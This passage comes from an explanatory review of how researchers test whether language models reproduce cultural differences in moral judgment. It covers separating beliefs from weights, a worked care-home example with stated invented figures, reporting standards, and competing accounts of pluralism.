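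Differences between a model's answers in different languages can also be mistaken for cultural differences. Translation can change the meaning of a dilemma, though Farid and colleagues checked their translations and found that they largely preserved it. A model may have been trained on too little Hindi to process a complicated story correctly. Its answers in one language may also draw on texts from other cultures. Farid and colleagues could not identify the cultural origin of much of the Arabic and Spanish material behind OLMo-2's answers. Even a model trained only on documents in one language would reflect the people who write online, who may be younger, richer and more urban than other speakers.

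### Separating the steps of a judgment

A few studies look at more than the final verdict. UniMoral records people's answers to a moral values questionnaire alongside their decisions. Farid and colleagues used it to test whether models' choices followed the values of the people who had judged each dilemma, and found few and inconsistent links. Concern for fairness predicted the models' choices in opposite directions in English and Spanish, and none of the values measured predicted them in Arabic, Chinese or Hindi. This is weak evidence that models ignore local values, because even a model that judged exactly like a typical Hindi speaker might not follow the values of the particular people who rated a given dilemma.

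In *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026) examined the internals of 14 models with 1 to 14 billion parameters to learn whether models have separate mechanisms for moral judgment. They wrote pairs of short English phrases that differ by a few words, such as "comforting a crying child at the playground" and "mocking a crying child at the playground". Other pairs involved prudence, etiquette, taste or evidence, and some described good or bad things without judging anyone's conduct. Five annotators checked the pairs, and 227 passed.

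The method works as follows:

1. Give the model the worse phrase followed by "is morally", and record how far it favours words such as "good" over words such as "wrong".
2. Run it again, but copy in the output of one internal component from a run with the better phrase.
3. Measure how far the answer moves. The further it moves, the more that component contributes to the verdict.

In each model, the researchers picked out the ten components that seemed most important for moral answers. These components mattered just as much for the other norms. Their share of the total effect on moral pairs, divided by their share on the other norms, averaged 1.00 (97.5% confidence interval 0.92 to 1.07). The researchers also found a single direction in each model, a pattern of changes to the numbers that represent a prompt. Adding it shifted moral, other normative and purely descriptive judgments alike in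 all 14 models.

The test could hardly have failed to suggest that models have a common measure for all values, because it reduced every answer to one number, the probability of 14 favourable words minus that of 14 unfavourable ones. Any system that must end a sentence with "good" or "bad" needs some way to turn different considerations into one answer. A person who must choose between honesty and peace of mind does this too, and may still have no common measure for the two.

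The models did identify which standard applied. When Liga and colleagues gave them a phrase followed by "is a matter of", the models chose the annotators' standard 81% to 92% of the time. In seven of the eight models tested for this, removing the information about the standard weakened moral verdicts, though only by 2% to 11%. So a model can contain information about an act that hardly affects its verdict, and a test that measures only verdicts will not detect that information.

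The word "morally" had a large effect inside the models. In one model, a set of features that seemed to respond to moral content had an average activity of 0.150 on moral prompts. Replacing "morally" with "typically" at the end of those prompts lowered it to 0.007. Adding "morally" to neutral prompts raised it from 0.001 to 0.096. Most of the apparent sensitivity to moral content was a response to this one word, which is another reason to vary the wording of any moral question.

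Liga and colleagues kept a pair only if at least four of the five annotators agreed on which phrase was better. Their results therefore describe how models judge cases that hardly anyone disputes, such as mocking a crying child. Researchers could use the same method to test phrases that two cultures judge in opposite ways, such as "hiding a diagnosis from a dying mother", and name a country in the prompt. This could show whether naming the country changes how a model represents the act or only its final verdict.

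## How to report cultural disagreement in a test of a model

A model can give the same verdict as the people it stands in for and still be wrong about their reasons. *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (Wu and Dreher, 2026) compared five models with 867 people from an earlier study. All read about a doctor who learns that a colleague is billing a health insurer for treatments that never took place. Depending on the version, the doctor keeps quiet or reports the fraud to the hospital, a regulator or a newspaper. People and models then rated the doctor's motives and moral character on six-point scales.

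People and models both rated the doctor more favorably for reporting the fraud. But reporting did not raise people's ratings of how much the doctor wanted to help others, while it raised every model's rating of that motive by 0.65 to 3.52 points. People also rated the doctor less favorably when the doctor seemed to want to harm the colleague, and this link was weaker in four of the models. A test that recorded only verdicts would have missed both differences. The study used one story and did not compare cultures, but a model answering for a particular culture could also match that culture's verdicts while differing in how it infers or weighs motives.

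### The steps in order

Researchers should put the same questions to people in each culture and to a model answering on their behalf. The table lists the steps and shows which ones researchers have tried with both people and models. The other steps come from research on people.

| Step | What the researcher does | Tried with people and models? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Asks for a description of the act before any verdict | No, inferred from research on people |
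| 2 | Asks how far the act has each property | Yes, in the story about the doctor |
| 3 | Asks for verdicts on many described cases and estimates the weights | Yes, for kidney patients, court cases, loans and self-driving cars |
| 4 | Checks that the ratings are comparable | Only in part |
| 5 | Fixes the disputed facts and asks for the verdict again | Only in part |
| 6 | Allows "neither" and refusals, and improves one option in steps | Only in part |
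| 7 | Splits each gap into shares from beliefs and from weights, with intervals | No, inferred from research on people |
| 8 | Asks again after information, discussion and time | No, inferred from research on people |
| 9 | Reports the spread of answers within each group and classifies the disagreement | The spread yes, the classification no |

The first three steps belong in separate sessions or, for a model, separate conversations, so that the verdict does not influence the description. Wu and Dreher collected motives and verdicts in a single response, so one may have influenced the other. Performance can also differ between stages. *Discerning What Matters* (2025) scored people and models on several parts of moral reasoning. GPT-4o, o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet beat people at weighting the relevant features of a case, but only Llama 3.3 beat them at reaching a clear conclusion. Those scores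 measure the quality of answers, not whether a model weights the features as a particular culture does.

Researchers have the most experience with estimating weights. Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gets the Kidney?*, asked people and models which of two patients should receive a kidney. When the patients differed only in age or only in drinking habits, the models mostly chose the same patient as the majority of people. When age favored one patient and drinking habits favored the other, people tended to put age first, while many models put drinking first. Most of the participants came from Western countries, so the study can't show whether the models would have matched another culture better.

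In *Whose Alignment?*, Weller and Barkett (2026) estimated weights for institutions. In one of their studies, five models judged loan applicants from a German dataset of past credit decisions. GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-v3.2 agreed with the past decisions about equally often (48% and 53% of the time), but GPT-5.4-mini approved 68% of the applicants and DeepSeek-v3.2 approved 5.5%.

Other researchers have used the Moral Machine's dilemmas about self-driving cars. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) estimates nine weights for each model and measures their overall distance from the pooled human weights, which does not show which weights are wrong or for which country. *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement* (2026) compares weights separately for each of 20 countries, which is closer to what a report on culture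 needs. But the dilemmas are suited only to comparing weights, because they state the facts and force a choice.

To assess comparability, Wu and Dreher checked only that answers about the same motive correlated, which is a weaker condition than measurement invariance. Both people and models met it, even though 45% to 71% of the models' responses gave the maximum score to all three questions about duty. As a useful precaution, Farid and colleagues averaged models' answers to a moral questionnaire over several wordings of the prompt.

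*On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) comes closest to the fifth step. People judged ambiguous dilemmas with and without a change of context. All three kinds of change made them more willing to break a rule, and the kind that concerned relationships had the largest effect. But the changes added new considerations instead of settling facts that two cultures dispute.

### Reporting the spread

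Models' answers tend to vary less than people's. In the kidney study, people chose the less popular patient 17% of the time, while models did so between 0.2% and 6% of the time. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) reports that people also drew on a more varied set of values than models did when giving reasons for their moral judgments.

A researcher also has to check whether the model reproduces the size of the differences between cultures. In *Cultural Divergence Preservation*, Chae, Choi and colleagues (2026) had four models play survey respondents from several countries. They measured how far each country's answers were from the average of all the countries, then divided the distance for the models by the distance for real people. A result of 100% means the simulated countries differ as much as the real ones.

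The prompting method that usually matched each country's answers best produced differences between countries that were only 14% to 59% as large as the real ones. Prompts that named the country and little else produced differences 184% to 501% as large as the real ones. These percentages would stay the same if the model swapped two countries' answers, as Chae and colleagues acknowledge, so researchers should publish each country's answers alongside them.

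*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) proposes that researchers state, at a minimum, what they want the model to do, which people they compared it with, how they sampled those people, how they collected answers from both the model and the people, and which measure tests their claim. For subgroups, they should also report sample sizes and margins of error.

### Which words the results permit

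Much of the confusion about cultural disagreement comes from using strong terms with weak evidence. The next table lists the evidence a researcher needs before using each term.

| Wording | Evidence it needs | What is not enough |
|---|---|---|
| "Judges a different act" | Verdicts converge once both sides judge the same full description | Different descriptions alone |
| "Differs in belief" | Comparable property ratings that differ, and a gap that shrinks when the facts are fixed | Reasons that people give after their verdict |
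| "Differs in weight" | Property ratings, and verdicts on cases that vary each property separately | Opposed verdicts |
| "Unshared value" | A weight that is near zero or reversed in one group | A weight too uncertain to tell from zero |
| "Incommensurable" | A trade-off test in which people stay undecided after one option improves | A refusal, or an even split between two groups |
| "Irreconcilable" | Disagreement that persists after information, discussion and time, with the conditions stated | Strong feelings, or a long history |
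| "Undetermined" | A missing or failed check, or results that fit more than one kind | |

The researcher needs to decide in advance how close to zero counts as "near zero". Wu and Dreher treated differences between two versions of their prompts as negligible if they were reliably smaller than 0.20 points on the six-point scale. For the care-home ratings used earlier, a margin of 0.1 on each weight would be reasonable, because raising a property from 0 to 10 would then move the verdict by at most one point. With that margin, a weight with an interval from −0.05 to 0.08 counts as near zero. If the interval runs from −0.3 to 0.5, the researcher hasn't learned enough to call the value shared or unshared.

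The kidney study may contain a reversed weight. When two patients differed only in how many family members depended on them, most people favoured the one with more dependants, and Claude 3.5 Haiku favoured the one with fewer. Before calling this an unshared value, a researcher would have to check whether the model's choice depended on an assumption about the patients, for instance that one with fewer responsibilities would recover better.

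Dickerson and colleagues also let people and models toss a coin. This is only part of a trade-off test, because a person who tosses a coin may think that the two patients have equal claims. To check this, the researcher still has to improve one patient's case slightly. The models seldom chose to toss a coin. The DeepSeek models picked the younger patient whatever the patients' health or drinking habits, which is a strict priority rather than indecision.

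A model's answers can't establish that two values are incommensurable for a culture, or that a disagreement is irreconcilable. These are claims about people, so the evidence has to come from people. Many honest reports will therefore list these points as undetermined in several cases.

### A sample report

Suppose researchers ask 400 adults in community B about moving a frail parent into a care home, and ask a model to answer as people in B would. The adults and the model answer on the same scales as in the earlier care-home example, and the numbers are again invented.

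| Result | People in B | Model answering for B |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the act | The parent moves in for good and the family visits | The same |
| Lost contact and safety expected | 5 and 4 | 7 and 5 |
| Scale check: lost contact with daily visits, and with two visits a year | 1 and 9 | 1 and 9 |
| Average verdict | −6.4 | −6.4 |
| Middle half of the verdicts | −8.4 to −4.4 | −6.7 to −6.1 |
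| Weight on lost contact (95% interval) | −1.6 (−1.7 to −1.5) | −1.2 (−1.3 to −1.1) |
| Weight on safety (95% interval) | 0.4 (0.3 to 0.5) | 0.4 (0.3 to 0.5) |
| Verdict with the facts fixed at 2 and 7 (95% interval) | −0.4 (−0.6 to −0.2) | 0.4 (0.2 to 0.6) |
| Stayed undecided or refused in the trade-off test | 5% | 0% |
| Second round after discussion | None | None |

The model's intervals reflect how much its answers vary across 20 wordings of each question. As Wu and Dreher point out, repeated answers from one system do not come from independent respondents, so asking one model 400 times would not be like asking 400 people.

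The total gap between the model and the people is zero, but the method for splitting a gap shows two errors that cancel. The model expects 2 more points of lost contact and 1 more point of safety than people in B do. At the mean weights, this lowers its verdict by 2.4 points (−1.4 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = −2.4). The model also minds lost contact less, which raises its verdict by 2.4 points (6 × 0.4). Using only the people's weights makes the two parts −2.8 and 2.8, and using only the model's makes them −2.0 and 2.0. The finding could then read:

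> The model matches B's average verdict. It predicts that a parent will lose more contact than people in B predict, and it gives that loss less weight. Differences in belief contribute −2.4 points (−2.9 to −1.9) and differences in weight contribute 2.4 points (1.6 to 3.2). The model and the people share both values. The model's verdicts vary much less than the people's.

Fixing the facts reveals the error in the weights. When the researchers stipulate a loss of 2 and a safety rating of 7, the model predicts that people in B will narrowly approve of the move, but they narrowly disapprove. The difference is small here because the two verdicts diverge by only 0.4 points for each point of lost contact. It would be larger for a perfectly safe home with a loss of 8, where the model's verdict would be −5.6 and the people's −8.8.

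The error matters more when the model answers for both sides of a dispute. Suppose that people in community A expect the same home as people in B, rated 5 and 4, but their weights are −0.4 and 1.0, which gives a verdict of 2. Answering for A, the model also reaches 2, but from ratings of 2 and 8 and weights of −1 and 0.5. It has now matched both communities' verdicts. In the model's answers, differing beliefs explain 82% of the gap between A and B, whereas they explain none of the gap between the actual communities, which expect the same home.

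With the facts fixed at 2 and 7, the model predicts that the gap will shrink from 8.4 points to 1.1, but the people's gap shrinks only to 6.6. A care home that trusted the model might publish its visiting hours and safety record to try to end the quarrel, but most of it would remain. The researchers should classify the disagreement between A and B as a difference in how much weight they give to shared values. The researchers can't tell whether it is irreconcilable, because nobody asked again after a discussion.

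### What each kind asks of a developer

A developer first has to decide whether the model should predict what people think or advise them. If families in B wrongly believe that a care home forbids visits, a model that predicts their verdict must take that belief into account, while a model that advises them should correct it. Wu and Bodhwani likewise separate learning what people believe from deciding how a system should act on those beliefs.

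When people from two cultures have different acts in mind, the model needs better descriptions of the acts more than it needs better values. It can ask the user what the act would involve before it answers. When people hold different factual beliefs about the same act, the developer should use separate tests for the model's factual expectations about each community and its moral judgments.

Differences in weight are harder to correct, though developers can sometimes correct them by stating the weights in the prompt. Weller and Barkett tried this with decisions of the European Court of Human Rights on the right to a fair trial. They measured how similar each model's weights were to the court's on a scale from −1 to 1. Stating the weights raised GPT-5.4-nano's score from −0.21 to 0.70. For the loans, the same method never brought a model above 0.21.

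The loans also show why a developer may not want a model to match past decisions perfectly. Those decisions gave an applicant's sex and marital status about as much weight as length of employment. A model that reproduced these weights could reproduce discrimination. An auditor could still use the estimated weights to see how the lender had been judging applicants.

When only some cultures hold a value, the model has to mention a consideration that some users will find irrelevant. If people in one community care whether a parent dies in the family house and people in another do not, a model that has learned only from the second community will leave this out of its advice, and users in the first may never learn that it was missing.

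When values are incommensurable, people have no common scale for weighing them, and the developer should not train the model to supply one. The model can describe the options and leave the choice open. However, training a model to do this only where people are undecided is difficult. Dickerson and colleagues trained four models on 3,960 human decisions, some of which were to toss a coin. The models began to choose the coin, but in more than 60% of those cases the person had made a definite choice.

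If people still disagree after getting more information and discussing it, a model that keeps offering facts will waste their time. It could instead help them find an arrangement both sides can accept, such as a one-month trial of a care home near the family. If the developer does not yet know what kind of disagreement it is, they should collect more answers before describing the model's behaviour as culturally accurate.

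### Rival ideas of pluralism

These recommendations assume that a model should reflect some cultural differences, but researchers disagree about which. Much of the field has avoided the question. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reviews 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and finds that most did not define values and relied on people's preferences instead.

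In 2024 Sorensen and colleagues distinguished three forms of pluralism, and later researchers have largely kept their terms. An "Overton" model presents the range of reasonable views, so on the care home question it would set out the cases for contact and for safety. A "steerable" model adopts a particular perspective on request, so it would answer as someone in B would if asked to. A "distributional" model gives each answer as often as a population does, so if matched to B it would approve of the move as often as people there do.

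Wu and Bodhwani sorted 29 papers by the form they tested and the people they used for comparison. None of the papers tested whether a model covers the range of views within a particular country or subgroup. The sample report includes a warning about the other two forms, because a test of either could pass that model if it measured only average verdicts.

Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, object that some human values do not deserve to be reflected. They want models to aim at competence within fixed limits of factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. Within these limits, models may follow local priorities across a wide range of legitimate trade-offs. Separating beliefs from weights makes the proposal easier to apply. If families in B overestimate the loss of contact, an adviser must correct them to meet the standard of factual accuracy. If they know the facts and still put contact first,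 their choice is a legitimate trade-off.

The minimum standard is less neutral than it may appear. Kazeev and Phan's definition of honesty rules out strategically incomplete answers, but some families want something much like that from the doctor of a dying parent. Kazeev and Phan would allow a model to decline to discuss the subject, but a patient can infer a good deal from a refusal.

Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026) argue in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* that how a model handles disagreement with its user matters most. A model that agrees with everyone will express many views across a million conversations, but each user will hear only their own. Vishwarupe and colleagues want models to admit the limits of a view, point out conflicts of value, and change position when they hear a good reason but not when a user merely insists. *The Deliberative Deficit* (2026)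 describes a related goal, "meta-consensus", in which people disagree about what to do but share an understanding of why. A model with the right weights could help a family reach it by pointing out that they all expect the same loss of contact but differ over how much it matters, whereas the model in the sample report would tell them the opposite.

Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), in *Positive Alignment*, would let users and communities choose the goals that a model pursues. They warn that a system built to promote human flourishing becomes paternalistic if it hides its own values and nudges people towards them. Their proposal suits private decisions, but it helps less when three siblings who have each chosen different goals must make one decision about their mother.

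### Fixed categories and correct weights

Mushkani's criticism in *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses* (2026) applies to the reporting procedure itself. Somebody has to choose the list of properties, and people whose outlook does not fit it can answer only in its terms. Mushkani calls this "ontological flattening". In one project, participants proposed 634 concepts for judging public spaces, and workshops reduced them to six criteria. Mushkani accepts such simplification if its scope is limited, its reasons are recorded, known dissent is preserved, and the people affected can get the categories changed.

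The care-home list could easily fail this standard. A daughter in B may believe that a parent who leaves the house breaks a tie with the family's ancestors. She can't express this belief using the list, and the researcher may wrongly conclude that she objects because she gives heavy weight to lost contact. To reduce this risk, researchers should draw the properties from the descriptions people gave in the first step, in every community they study, keep "none of these" as an answer, and publish what they left out. Some outlooks may not fit any list of separate properties, and for those the report should quote what people said and leave the weights blank.

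Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, goes further and argues, following Isaiah Berlin, that values have no correct weights. A designer can put off choosing weights by keeping every option that no other option beats on all the values at once. But when the system eventually has to act, it will rely on hidden weights, choose arbitrarily, or ask a person. Spizzirri thinks asking a person about every decision is impractical.

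This is a serious difficulty for a system that acts alone, but a smaller one for a chatbot that advises a family, because the family expects to make the decision anyway. A report on cultural disagreement doesn't need correct weights either. Its weights describe how people's verdicts change from case to case, and those verdicts may be mistaken. But if Berlin is right about a pair of values, some people will have no stable weights to describe, which is why the procedure includes the trade-off test.

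### Differences within a community

A single figure for B can be misleading because it hides disagreement within the community. In the sample report, the middle half of the verdicts in B ran from −8.4 to −4.4, which is wide enough to suggest two camps. If half the people give lost contact a weight of −1.2 and the other half give it −2.0, the average is −1.6, which describes neither half.

The model's weight of −1.2 would then be exactly right for half of B. With the facts fixed, that half would answer 0.4, as the model did, and the other half would answer −1.2. The model would still be wrong about how much contact people expect a parent to lose. But its error about weights would be that it had learned from only one camp, perhaps because that camp writes more online.

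Wu and Bodhwani give a starker example. One group chooses an option 80% of the time, and another group of equal size chooses it 20% of the time. A model that swaps these two rates still correctly predicts the rate for the whole population, 50%.

Researchers can meet the objection by estimating each person's weights and looking for clusters before averaging. This takes more verdicts from each respondent, and small clusters give uncertain results, so researchers will sometimes have to report that the sample was too small to tell. They should also compare the differences within B with those between A and B. If the groups within B differ from each other as much as the two communities do, "cultural disagreement" is a poor name for the dispute.

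### The cost of asking more

Matching verdicts takes one question per person. The full procedure might take an hour of each person's time, with a second round months later, and would be expensive to run in several languages. The extra work is unnecessary for some purposes, such as when a company only wants to predict how B will answer a fixed survey question next month and doesn't need to know B's reasons.

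Wrong reasons can produce wrong answers when the facts change. The sample model was accurate about the care homes that people in B had in mind but wrong about a better one. This matters because families who ask for advice often ask about a home, a treatment or a law that is new to them. A simple first check is to add one or two cases with fixed facts to an ordinary verdict test, chosen so that different weights would lead to different verdicts. If the model and the people still agree, the researcher can stop. If they don't, she can ask for the properties, and reserve the trade-off test and the second round for disputes that someone wants to call "incommensurable" or "irreconcilable".

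Collecting the human answers is the expensive part, but researchers can reuse them. Chae and colleagues calculate their human baseline once for each survey and apply it to every model and prompting method, though they need a new one whenever the countries, questions or response scales change. People's values also change, so a model that reflects current values may score lower against a baseline from ten years ago.
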